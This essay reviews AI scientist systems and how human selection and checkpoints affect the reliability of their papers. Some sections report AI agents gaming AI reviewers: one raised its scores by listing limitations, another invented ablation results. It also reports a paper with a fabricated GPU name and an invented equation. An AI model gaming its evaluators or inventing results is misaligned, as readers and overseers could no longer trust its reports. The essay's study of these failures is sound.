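# Autonomous and human-in-the-loop AI scientist systems: how human control affects the reliability of generated research papers

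## How an AI system produces a research paper, and what makes the paper reliable

An AI scientist system is software in which language models carry out several steps of research and write the paper. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce prose, plans and computer code on request. The language model that a system runs on is called its underlying model, and the software around that model assigns tasks and stores results. Most of these systems use language models as agents, which work in a loop, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and choosing each next step based on the results. The systems usually study machine learning, because experiments in that field are computer programs and need no laboratory.

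Developers of AI scientist systems disagree about how much of the work to automate. Some want the system to go from idea to paper without human involvement. Others would automate only the writing, have people make a few important decisions, or rely on software to check every claim. To judge between these approaches, it helps to know how a system produces a paper and where the process can go wrong.

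### From a question to a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, wrote a paper on neural networks that handle simple arithmetic. A network that has learned to do this may still fail on an expression that combines familiar pieces in a new way. The network represents each symbol as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The system's paper was about whether the network would handle new combinations better if training penalised large jumps between one embedding and the next.

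People first gave the system the theme of deep learning's limits and failures, and it returned a pool of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and proposed experiments. It also searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to drop ideas too close to published work. The plan for this paper was ambitious and included tests on machine translation.

The next step was to design the experiment, which compared a network trained with the penalty to the same network trained without it. Both were scored on a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. Agents then wrote the code, ran it, read the error messages when it crashed and tried again. The plan shrank at some point, and the finished paper covers short, artificial arithmetic expressions and contains nothing on translation.

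For the analysis, the system turned the saved numbers into plots and notes. The penalty had not helped, and in some settings it had made things worse. The system then filled in a blank conference template section by section and searched Semantic Scholar again for papers to cite.

The paper then went through peer review, in which other researchers read a paper, list its faults, score it and recommend for or against publication. In machine learning, conferences handle much of this review. A conference workshop is a smaller meeting held alongside a conference, often for exploratory work, and is easier to get into. The workshop that reviewed this paper accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference, the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, accepted 32%. Three human reviewers at the workshop gave the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was high enough for acceptance.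 The AI Scientist also has an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers as a peer reviewer would.

The last step is release. Authors can publish the paper through the venue that reviewed it, or post it online as a preprint without waiting for peer review. The Sakana team had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any generated paper that passed peer review, and it withdrew this one.

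Surveys divide the process differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) lists six stages, from literature review to manuscript assembly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists four, ending with peer review. Neither includes a stage for choosing among finished papers or for releasing one, both of which people usually do.

### Which decisions people keep

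The degree of human control over a paper is best described by listing the decisions people make themselves. Six matter: what question to study, how to design the experiment, how to interpret the results, what to write, which outputs to select, and what to release.

Runs are usually labeled either fully automated or human-in-the-loop. In a fully automated run, no person makes a decision between the starting instruction and the finished paper. A human-in-the-loop run pauses so that a person can approve, correct or redirect it. A checkpoint is a fixed place where the run waits for that decision. In co-pilot mode, a person contributes at several chosen decision points, but not at every step.

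Papers apply these labels inconsistently, even to the same system. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that starts from a person's research idea, reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report, with as much user feedback as the person chooses to give. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the system as a co-pilot for human researchers. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later project built on the same software, runs it in autonomous mode, without human intervention. Luo and colleagues classify it as fully automated from hypothesis to paper, even though the idea comes from a person. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from the main comparison on the ground that it does not run end to end under fair conditions.

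Selection causes more trouble because readers cannot see it in the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the team's own posted copy of the article on The AI Scientist, reports that people kept one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experiments and one of 24 write-ups for the arithmetic paper. Nobody edited the code or the text. An earlier report on the same trial, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), calls this filtering "meta-selection", denies that it amounts to human-in-the-loop work, and compares it to a professor deciding which student's paper is ready to submit. The earlier report counts about forty ideas for all three submitted papers, while the later one counts 161. The team argues that without the filtering the same paper would still have appeared, but among many others and at greater cost.

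This seems right to me as a defence of the claim that a machine *can* write such a paper, and it is a fair answer to anyone who suspects hidden editing. But it is no guide to the quality of the system's next paper. If one generated paper in ten is sound, a reader who picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting a sound one. Someone who can recognise a sound paper and chooses from 24 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%, chance of finding one. Real write-ups of one idea share that idea's faults, so the true gain would be smaller, but selection would still clearly help.

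Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much selecting among papers affects their quality. They ran their own system, AutoResearchClaw, once on each of ten topics with no human input. Eight runs produced a valid paper, and those papers averaged 4.03 on a ten-point quality scale. In a separate test, they ran the system three times on each of the same topics and kept the best-scoring result, which gave an average of 5.62 across all ten. The difference is large for papers from one system, but Liu and colleagues caution that the two set-ups differ, and the selection was made by score rather than by a person.

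The Sakana team's selection criteria covered scientific quality as well as appearance. One criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the proposed idea, which is among the checks readers most want done. The project as a whole therefore does not count as full automation, though each run may, from the chosen idea onward.

*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes papers but does no research. People supply a summary of the idea, a log of the experiments, a template and the conference's guidelines. Google's Co-Scientist works at the start of the research process, where its agents debate hypotheses, according to Liu and colleagues. It runs no experiments, and Song and colleagues class it as human-in-the-loop. AutoResearchClaw takes a research idea through 23 stages, and its user picks one of seven settings, from no human input to approval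 at every stage.

| System | Question | Design | Interpretation | Text | Selection | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People set the theme, the system proposes ideas | System | System | System | People, at each stage of the workshop trial | People |
| PaperOrchestra | People | People | Shared: people supply the findings | System | People | People |
| Agent Laboratory | People | System, with optional feedback | System, with optional feedback | System, with optional feedback | People | People |
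| AutoResearchClaw | People | System or person, by setting | System or person, by setting | System or person, by setting | People | People |
| Google's Co-Scientist | Shared: the system proposes hypotheses | People run the experiments | People | People | People | People |

The two right-hand columns barely vary, which may be why descriptions of these systems often omit them. The selection column is the first to ask about when comparing average quality.

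### Five questions about a finished paper

Reliability is the extent to which a reader can trust a paper's sources, numbers, methods and conclusions. A paper can be reliable in one of these respects and unreliable in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

1. Do the sources exist, and do they say what the paper claims?
2. Do the numbers come from real runs?
3. Does the experiment test the question?
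4. Do the conclusions follow from the results?
5. Can others reproduce the work?

A citation can name a real source and still be wrong. The arithmetic paper used an LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences, and credited its invention to a 2016 textbook, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber invented it in 1997. A program that only looks up titles would accept the citation because the textbook exists.

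Fabrication means reporting a number, result or source that does not exist in the record of the work. Yamada and colleagues examined another paper by The AI Scientist, on a type of generative model, and found that its main results matched the experimental logs exactly, including the rounding. But the paper named the wrong graphics chip, because the system had no information about which chip it was running on and filled in a plausible one. One remedy for invented results is a results registry, a locked list of all values the experiments produced. Software checks the numbers in the paper against this list.

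A registry doesn't show whether the experiment was sound. When the Sakana team read the code behind the arithmetic paper, it found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. A test set is supposed to contain examples the network was not trained on. With that much overlap, a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill, even though every score in the paper came from a real run. The team's summary of the workshop reviews lists concerns about the motivation for the penalty and the narrow range of experiments, but doesn't mention the overlap.

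An invented example illustrates the gap. Someone asks a system whether a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative learns better when trained on short reviews before long ones. The system finds six real papers on the order of training examples and summarises them correctly. It makes one list of reviews sorted by length and one unsorted, trains the program five times on each, and reports average accuracies of 84.1% and 84.3%. Both figures match the logs. The system concludes in its paper that order makes no difference. But the training code contains a routine line that shuffles the data before every pass, so all ten runs used a random order. The experiment therefore did not test the question, even though the paper's sources and figures are accurate.

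In one of AutoResearchClaw's runs without human input, the system was to compare eight methods of cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data. All eight methods returned a bias of exactly zero, which left nothing to compare. The system wrote the paper anyway, and its number check passed the paper because the zeros were in the log.

A paper can draw a wrong conclusion even from a good test. The paper with the wrong chip reported a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset, though its error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093 and lower was better. A reader can at least catch this kind of fault from the paper itself, by checking whether a higher or lower value is better.

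Many other faults are not visible in the finished paper, so whether others can reproduce the work depends on what its authors release with the text. Luo and colleagues looked for four methodological faults: choosing convenient benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and running many experiments but reporting only those that came out well. They had a language model judge whether generated papers had these faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require both for generated research, which seems a modest request because the software produces them anyway.

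Code and logs let other people look for a fault, but rerunning the code is not enough to find it. Anyone who repeated the film-review experiment from the released files would get about the same two accuracies and would learn nothing about whether the order of the reviews matters.

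## The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation argue that people are the slowest part of research. A laboratory can test only as many hypotheses as its staff have time for, and a run that needs someone's approval stops until that person answers. Software that needs no approval can run day and night, in as many copies as its owner can pay for.

The best-known supporters are the team behind The AI Scientist, whose senior members include Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Yamada and colleagues write that such systems "could greatly accelerate scientific discovery" if people develop them responsibly. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), a post that AI agents drafted and the institute's staff edited, makes the argument from speed more fully. According to the post, human time has always limited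 science, because a researcher can test only so many ideas in a year and a field can review only so many papers. Many copies of an AI scientist system running in parallel could explore directions that would take human researchers decades, though the post gives no calculation for that figure. People would then spend their time choosing questions and noticing surprising results.

The argument also assumes that paper quality will rise with little further effort. The same software should produce better papers when a company releases a better language model, and using more computing power on each paper should help too. Yamada and colleagues argue from the history of machine learning that once a method "begins to work (even with clear flaws)", a few years of larger scale and better models can take it past human performance. They cite METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which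 found that the length of tasks these systems can reliably complete doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Systems that can complete longer tasks should have fewer crashes and half-finished experiments, but it is less clear that they will be better at choosing which experiments are worth running.

Parallel runs help only if they try different things, but Yamada and colleagues report that The AI Scientist often produces very similar ideas in different runs, so the number of distinct ideas grows much more slowly than the number of runs. They also describe a more encouraging case, in which the system proposed an idea that a human team later pursued independently and published in a physics journal, although the human team carried it out better.

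### Starting from human code

The AI Scientist exists in two forms. The earlier one needs a template, a working program written by people that trains a small model with a well-known method. Yamada and colleagues used three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on simple two-dimensional patterns of points. Another trains a small language model on texts such as Shakespeare's works. The third is for studying "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples.

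A run begins with the template and one or two sample ideas. The system proposes changes to the program one at a time and keeps them in a list so that new ideas can build on old ones. It scores each idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility, then searches the literature for up to ten rounds to check whether the idea is new.

The system next plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template for each one. If the program crashes, Aider can try to fix it up to four times. Each experiment has a limit of two hours. The system keeps a journal with notes on every result, which it uses to plan the next experiment and later to write the paper. Aider then writes the paper, with up to 20 rounds of searching for works to cite.

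This form of the system wrote the paper that named the wrong graphics chip. The paper's idea, the sixth in a run on diffusion models, was to split the network into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail, and let the network learn how much weight to give each. The system rated the idea 9 for interest and 8 each for novelty and feasibility. The new network's error was 12.8% lower than the original's on a pattern of points in the shape of a dinosaur. But the team, which knows this field well, doubted the paper's explanation, because almost nothing in the design would make one branch handle shape and the other detail. The team compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not fully understand why it worked.

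The team tested four underlying models on all three templates. Across the templates, each model had 154 ideas to work on, 150 of which it had generated itself. The automated reviewer scored the finished papers on the ten-point scale used by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where 5 means a borderline accept.

| Underlying model | Papers completed from 154 ideas | Average score, lowest to highest template | Best single score |
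|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 2.9 to 3.4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 2.6 to 2.8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 2.6 to 2.8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 2 |

Each template took about 12 hours on eight graphics processors, and each paper cost roughly $10 to $15. This is good evidence for the claim about speed, since no research group writes dozens of papers overnight. But the scores are low, and no model averaged as high as 4 on any template. Yamada and colleagues regard a conference score of 4 as roughly the borderline for a workshop.

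### Searching without a template

The later version of The AI Scientist writes its own starting code, so people need to supply only a broad theme. It begins by writing short research proposals in the style of an abstract, searching the literature as it writes. It can also fetch public datasets by itself. In the set-up that Yamada and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and GPT-4o inspects the plots.

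The experiments go through four stages. The system first gets a simple version of the experiment to run. It then tunes the settings that control training, such as how fast the network learns. Next, it carries out the main research plan. Finally, it runs ablations, in which it removes or changes one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of attempts. Each node is one attempt, consisting of a program, its results and plots, and any error message. At each step, the system picks several nodes and works on them in parallel. A language model tries to fix the code if an attempt failed, or writes a variation that might improve on it if it succeeded. A model that can read images also checks the plots, and an attempt with missing labels or a misleading graph counts as a failure. When the stage ends, a language model picks the most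 promising attempt, and the next stage starts from it.

For the workshop papers, the system could make 21 attempts in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, and each attempt could take up to an hour. A whole paper takes between several hours and 15 hours. Yamada and colleagues print the records of one run, from August 2025, on a training penalty meant to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues. In the fourth stage, the system tested four ways of setting the penalty's strength during training. Keeping it fixed worked about as well as the more elaborate methods, and the system recommended it in its notes as a strong baseline.

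Tree search automates decisions that a researcher would otherwise make many times a day, such as whether to fix an experiment or abandon it. Because it chooses partly by results, it can select an experiment at the end of a stage whose score was lucky or inflated by a programming fault. The system guards against luck by repeating some experiments with different random starting values and reporting the average. Repetition does not protect against faults in the code, such as the overlap between training and test data in the arithmetic paper.

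### The workshop test

Scores from the team's own software could not establish whether the papers were any good, so Yamada and colleagues sent three papers from the template-free system to human reviewers. The papers went through the same blind review as everyone else's. The team calls this an "AI Scientist Turing Test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in conversation.

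The venue was "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that welcomes negative results. The conference leadership, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The workshop took place before the release of Claude Sonnet 4, so an older model, most likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the code.

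One of the three was the arithmetic paper. Another studied how wrong labels in the training data affect a network's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The third was about detecting crop pests in photographs. The arithmetic paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team then withdrew it, as agreed. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

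This was a real achievement for a machine. The reviewers mainly praised the paper for showing clearly why a plausible idea had failed, which was fair on the evidence they had, but they may not all have read it closely. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 reported a confidence of 2. On the review form, that score means it is "quite likely" that the reviewer missed central parts of the paper.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge the main objections to reading much into the result. People chose which outputs to submit. For the paper on wrong labels, they kept one of 6 experiments and one of 7 write-ups, and for the pest paper, one of 136 ideas, one of 16 experiments and one of 6 write-ups. People also had a large part in deciding what the pest paper was about. The team rewrote the system's instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, picked out several real-world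 datasets for it, including the pest photographs, and then selected an idea that suited those photographs.

The workshop's standard was also modest, since it accepted about 70% of submissions. Three papers are too few to show how the system compares with the workshop's usual authors. If three typical submissions each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would get in about 22% of the time. The system's one acceptance in three is therefore consistent with typical workshop quality, but also with much lower quality.

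Researchers on the team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference and that only one was good enough for a workshop. The automated reviewer also rejected all three by the conference standard. When the team adjusted the reviewer's instructions to suit a workshop, it accepted only the arithmetic paper.

Yamada and colleagues concede more than these objections require. They advise readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value, and to treat them as "hints of promising ideas" to follow up. A reader looking for hints can tolerate many bad papers, as long as the good ones are easy to find. In the near term, they expect such systems to work alongside human researchers. Their case is therefore more modest than "full automation" suggests.

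### Better models and more computing

The most important evidence for the team's optimism is a comparison of underlying models by release date. Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with 11 models, from GPT-3.5 to models released in mid-2025. Each model produced six papers in the template-free form (two write-ups for each of three ideas) and three in the template form. The automated reviewer's scores rose with release date, and the team reports a probability below 0.00001 of a trend this strong appearing by chance. With the most recent models, the average paper came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

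The trend is probably real, since older models often failed to produce working code. It is harder to interpret because the scores came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The team reports that the model predicts conference decisions about as well as a second panel of human reviewers does, but it is given only the finished paper, where faults in the code rarely show. Newer models also write more polished prose, so the scores may have risen because the writing improved rather than the research.

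The test of computing power used Claude Sonnet 4 and allowed a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts in the last two stages of the search. Scores rose with the number of attempts. At each level, the system wrote six papers, again from three ideas, and the automated reviewer scored each paper five times. Yamada and colleagues calculated their margin of error from all 30 scores. But scoring the same paper five times gives little information about how much papers differ from one another, so the real uncertainty is larger than their graph suggests.

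More attempts also give the software more results to choose from. Part of the gain from extra computing therefore comes from selection, which a language model does during the run instead of a person doing it afterwards. This helps the case for full automation because it suggests that software can take over some of the filtering that people did for the workshop, although the filtering will only be as good as the software's ability to recognise a sound result.

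### A larger output: FARS

The claim about volume has since had a much larger trial with Analemma's Fully Automated Research System (FARS), in which a group of agents generates ideas, designs and runs experiments, and writes papers. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, report that FARS started on 12 February 2026, ran continuously for more than 417 hours, and produced over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. The code, intermediate files, and a review of each paper are public.

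The reviews came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service that uses AI to review uploaded papers. Pal and Mueller analysed the first 103 papers and found that about 76% scored between 5 and 6 out of 10, a range they label "acceptable". Very few scored 6 or more. The low-scoring papers tended to have weak comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical testing. Pal and Mueller conclude that good papers differed from bad ones more in rigour than in novelty.

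They also looked at whether the system kept exploring. They mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, and found that later papers increasingly filled previously sparse areas. This counts against the worry that a long run only repeats itself. But distance on the map measures only how different the papers' subjects are, so a paper can be far from all the others without being worth reading.

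Pal and Mueller built their map for people who have to supervise such a system, noting that nobody can inspect hundreds of papers by hand. That limit weakens the argument that full automation is faster, because if people must still read the papers before anyone relies on them, automating the earlier steps moves the delay from writing to reading.

### ScientistTwo

The strongest claim for full automation so far comes from *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026). It describes a system from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo that tries to improve on published research. A person gives the system a recent conference paper and its code as the problem to work on. The system then runs without human involvement until it produces a new paper or stops without one.

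The system first lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas to fix them, and ranks those ideas by novelty. It tests the best ideas on a small part of the data, alongside its own rerun of the published method. An agent acting as critic then drops each idea, approves it for a full test, or sends it back for adjustment. The system uses the logs of both failures and successes to develop further ideas, for up to four rounds. If no idea beats the published result, it stops without writing anything.

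When an idea succeeds, the system runs ablations to find the source of the improvement. In one case, its new method for medical time series beat the published one on five of six measures. The critic traced the gain to general training settings unrelated to the new idea, so the system discarded a result that many human authors would have been tempted to publish.

PaperOrchestra, the writing system, then drafts the paper, and an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores it. If the score is below 8 out of 10, other agents plan and run extra experiments to answer the criticisms, and the system revises the draft, up to two times. A final agent decides whether the paper is good enough or whether the idea needs more work.

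Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 problems from papers at three leading conferences, using Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 as the main underlying models. It completed 86 papers. Each took two to three days, and the average cost was about $3,765 in the part of the test for which they report costs. They report an average improvement of 25.2% over the published methods, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

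Of the 86 papers that ScientistTwo completed, 62 (72.1%) met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that the system did not use during its own work. As a share of all 107 problems, the rate is 58%. ScholarPeer gave a higher rate, 91.9%, but the system had revised its papers to satisfy ScholarPeer, and two of ScientistTwo's authors had also helped to build that reviewer.

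Nam and colleagues also gave the original human papers to the Stanford reviewer, which makes the 72.1% easier to interpret.

| Source of the problems | Human papers that passed | ScientistTwo papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 60.0% of 5 | 75.0% of 4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 76.3% of 38 | 75.8% of 33 |
| ICML 2026, highlighted papers | 96.9% of 64 | 69.4% of 49 |

ScientistTwo's papers did about as well as ordinary accepted papers at NeurIPS. They did clearly worse than the papers that ICML, another leading conference, selected as highlights, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system has not reached that level. Across all the problems, the reviewer passed 88% of the human papers.

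The results of the revisions are a reason for caution about AI judges. On the ICML problems, ScholarPeer passed 23 of the 49 first drafts, 39 after one round of revision and 46 after two. The Stanford reviewer passed 24, then 36, then 34. The first round seems to have improved the papers, since both reviewers passed more of them. The second round raised the count only for ScholarPeer, whose criticisms the system was answering.

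This evidence is better than most because human judges also took part. Nine experienced reviewers compared the 33 papers from the NeurIPS problems with accepted human papers. Nam and colleagues report an overall average of 3.0 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. The system's papers scored 3.5 for the range of their experiments and 2.9 for the soundness of their methods.

ScientistTwo seems to be a large advance on earlier systems. Nam and colleagues tested 46 papers from seven other systems, and the Stanford reviewer passed none of them. It gave three papers by the template-free AI Scientist an average score of 2.5, compared with 5.7 for ScientistTwo. However, FARS was not among the seven, and most of its papers had scored between 5 and 6 on the same service some months earlier. Better underlying models may explain part of the improvement since The AI Scientist, as Clune's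 team predicted. ScientistTwo also spends far more on each paper and gets far more help at the start.

That help matters for the argument about removing people, because a published paper supplies a question that human reviewers have already judged worth asking, a method to beat, data to test it on and code that runs. In this respect ScientistTwo is more like the earlier, template-based AI Scientist than the one that began with a workshop's theme. Nam and colleagues tried once to have the system continue from its own work. They started it on a method for splitting text into the pieces that language models read, then twice gave it its own improved method as the next problem. It reported successive relative gains of 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%, and the Stanford reviewer scored the three papers 6.5, 5.6 and 7.1.

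## The case for automating only the writing

ScientistTwo uses PaperOrchestra to write its papers, but PaperOrchestra can also write up research done by people. A more cautious approach than full automation is to have people choose the question, run the experiments and work out what they found, and then have a machine turn their notes into a paper.

One argument for automating only the writing is that much of the work of writing a conference paper is routine, such as formatting tables, finding related papers and fitting the text to a page limit. The researchers also have a record of their work before the program writes anything, so they can check every number in the draft against a source the program did not produce. Because they ran the experiments, they are also likely to notice when a draft describes something they never did. Song and colleagues add that systems such as The AI Scientist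 can write papers only from the files their own experiments produce, so they are of no use to a researcher with a folder of notes.

PaperOrchestra automates the writing of a paper, but it runs no experiments and cannot start without the researchers' summary and log. Once started, it produces a finished PDF in about 40 minutes without human intervention. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, discusses PaperOrchestra's benchmark under the heading "Fully Automated Paper Generation", alongside The AI Scientist. That label fits the writing, but it makes PaperOrchestra easy to mistake for a fully automated scientist.

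### From notes to a manuscript

PaperOrchestra works in five steps. An outline agent first reads all the notes and plans which figures to draw, what literature to search for and what each section should cover.

The second and third steps run at the same time. For the figures, a tool called PaperBanana draws plots and diagrams, then redraws them using criticism from a model that can read images. For the literature review, a language model searches the web for papers, and the program looks up each one in Semantic Scholar. The program keeps a paper only if the title roughly matches, the database has an abstract, and the paper appeared before a cutoff date. An agent then writes the introduction and the related-work section, citing at least 90% of the papers kept and no others.

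The lookup is a good defence against invented references, but not against real sources cited for claims they don't support. The 90% quota may also lead the agent to cite papers that have little to do with the subject.

In the fourth step, a single call to the underlying model produces the abstract, method, experiments and conclusion, with tables built from the numbers in the log.

In the fifth step, an automated reviewer called AgentReview criticises the draft and an agent revises it in response. PaperOrchestra keeps the new version if its overall review score rises, or if that score stays level and the scores on separate criteria show no net drop. Otherwise it restores the previous version and stops. When language models compared drafts from before and after this step, they preferred the revised draft 79% to 81% of the time and never preferred the original.

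Song and colleagues instruct the revising agent to ignore requests for new experiments, because it cannot run any, and never to "explicitly state a limitation". They added the second rule after early tests, in which the agent raised its review scores by listing missing comparisons as limitations. The rule prevents this, but when a reviewer rightly points out a missing comparison, the revision will neither supply it nor tell readers that it is missing. The instructions for the fourth step do suggest discussing limitations, but only as "nice to have".

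### The test on published papers

To test writing separately from research, Song and colleagues built a benchmark called PaperWritingBench from 200 accepted papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from CVPR 2025, a leading computer vision conference. The original researchers' notes were unavailable, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reconstructed an idea summary and an experimental log from each finished paper. PaperOrchestra and two baselines then each wrote a paper from this material. The baselines were a single call to a language model and the writing part of the template-free AI Scientist. All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro for writing and had the figures from the original papers.

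Eleven AI researchers judged the results for 40 of the papers. They compared two manuscripts side by side, without knowing where either came from, and chose a winner or declared a tie. They compared PaperOrchestra's version of each paper with both rivals' versions and the human original, which made 120 pairs. Some pairs had more than one judge, so there were 180 judgments in total.

Song and colleagues report win margins, meaning PaperOrchestra's percentage of wins minus its opponent's. PaperOrchestra beat the other AI writers by 50 to 68 points on the literature review and by 14 to 38 points on the whole paper. It won or tied 43% of the literature review comparisons against the human originals, and the judges also preferred the human papers overall.

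Much of PaperOrchestra's lead in literature review probably comes from citing more sources. It cited 46 to 48 papers on average, compared with 10 to 14 for the other systems and about 59 for the human authors. Its lead was smaller for whole papers, which suggests that the rest of the writing improved less.

Blind judgments by researchers are better evidence than scores from an AI reviewer. But the judges in this test chose the manuscript they thought was better, and their guidelines did not ask them to compare either one with the log, so a well-written paper that misreported an experiment could have won.

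### What reconstructed notes leave out

Song and colleagues say on their project page that the benchmark mimics the point when the experiments are complete but drafting has not begun. Real notes at that point include failed runs, omit some settings, and sometimes contain two different values for the same result. Notes reconstructed from an accepted paper have few of these problems, because the authors had already tidied up their results and reviewers had read them.

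The reconstructed summary and log should also agree with each other, since both come from the same paper. In a real project, the work often departs from the plan, as it did when The AI Scientist planned tests on translation and never ran them. *Camyla* (2026) describes a system for research on medical images that, before writing, compares the original proposal with the final code, lists what the work dropped, added or changed, and corrects the description of the method. PaperOrchestra has no equivalent step, and its inputs do not include the code.

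The logs also contain much of the original authors' thinking. Song and colleagues print one for TSAM, a system that outlines objects in video using sound and a written description. TSAM did slightly worse than a rival when the described object was absent, and the log includes the reason, which is that the model TSAM was built on always tries to outline something. PaperOrchestra only had to repeat this explanation, which someone had already worked out.

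According to another remark in the same log, removing the part of TSAM that tracks changes over time did the most damage in an ablation. The log's table supports this only for kinds of object that TSAM had seen in training, where the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 43.4% to 33.1%. For unfamiliar kinds, the overlap fell only from 54.6% to 50.5%, whereas removing the two modules that convert sound and text into prompts cut it to 40.6%. A researcher writing up these results would have good reason to qualify the claim, but PaperOrchestra's revising agent is instructed to treat the log as "the Ground Truth".

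### Sparse and detailed notes

Song and colleagues also tested how much detail PaperOrchestra needs. They wrote two summaries of each idea, a sparse one of about 590 words without equations and a detailed one of about 1,070 words that kept the equations and definitions. Language models comparing the resulting papers as a whole preferred the one based on the detailed summary in 43% to 56% of comparisons and the one based on the sparse summary in 18% to 24%, with the rest tied. The literature reviews did about equally well with either summary.

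This is some indirect evidence that papers improve when people contribute more. No person wrote either summary or judged the papers, and the extra detail came from research that was already complete.

Two papers from this test show the harm done by missing detail more clearly than the win rates do. The original paper described a neural network for problems such as planning delivery routes. The network calculates how strongly each place on a route should influence another by matching a "query" from one against a "key" from the other, taking into account the distance between them. In the paper PaperOrchestra wrote from the detailed summary, the distance changes both the query and the key. In the one it wrote from the sparse summary, the distance changes the key and the information that then passes between the places, but not the query.

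Those are two different networks. Gemini had instructions to preserve the original equations in the detailed summary, so the formula in the other paper is almost certainly invented, even though PaperOrchestra's instructions forbid incorrect mathematics. Song and colleagues use the pair to illustrate technical depth, but the more serious difference is that one paper probably describes a method nobody used.

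### Does the text match the log?

Nobody knows how often PaperOrchestra makes such errors. Song and colleagues measured its coverage of the literature, the quality of its literature reviews, its scores from AI reviewers and how often judges preferred its papers. They report no measure, in the main text or appendices, of how accurately its papers report the log. Their safeguard is to instruct the system to copy numbers exactly and check every numerical claim against the log.

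Instructions alone may not stop a writing agent from inventing results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier system whose writing agent often invented ablation studies when an AI reviewer complained of too few, and the paper's review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results did not reliably stop it unless it also had enough real results to work from. PaperOrchestra's rule to ignore requests for new experiments addresses this failure and may work better with a newer model, but Song and colleagues give no figures that show whether it does.

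The closest estimate comes from *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026), a similar test of general coding agents, rather than PaperOrchestra, on 51 recent papers. The agents received a short overview of each paper, along with its tables, figures, references and, where available, code, and wrote the paper again from these materials. A language model then looked for claims that contradicted the original, such as wrong numbers, invented results or misdescribed methods, and a second AI check removed false alarms. A separate score from 1 to 5 measured how well each generated paper covered the points it should contain.

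| Writing agent and underlying model | Presentation score | Contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code in teams, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 |

The agent with the best presentation score made more than three times as many contradictory claims as Codex with GPT-5.4. This is a problem for any test in which judges only pick the better paper. When Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the claims flagged by software, 96% were real errors. They did not look for errors the software had missed, so the true totals may be higher.

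They also varied the length of the overview for 12 of the papers. With Sonnet 4.6, expanding it from about 460 words to about 1,490 cut the contradictions from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper. This is stronger evidence for detailed notes than the preferences in Song and colleagues' test, because it is based on a count of errors. It also suggests that a researcher who provides only a page of notes will get a paper with mistakes in it.

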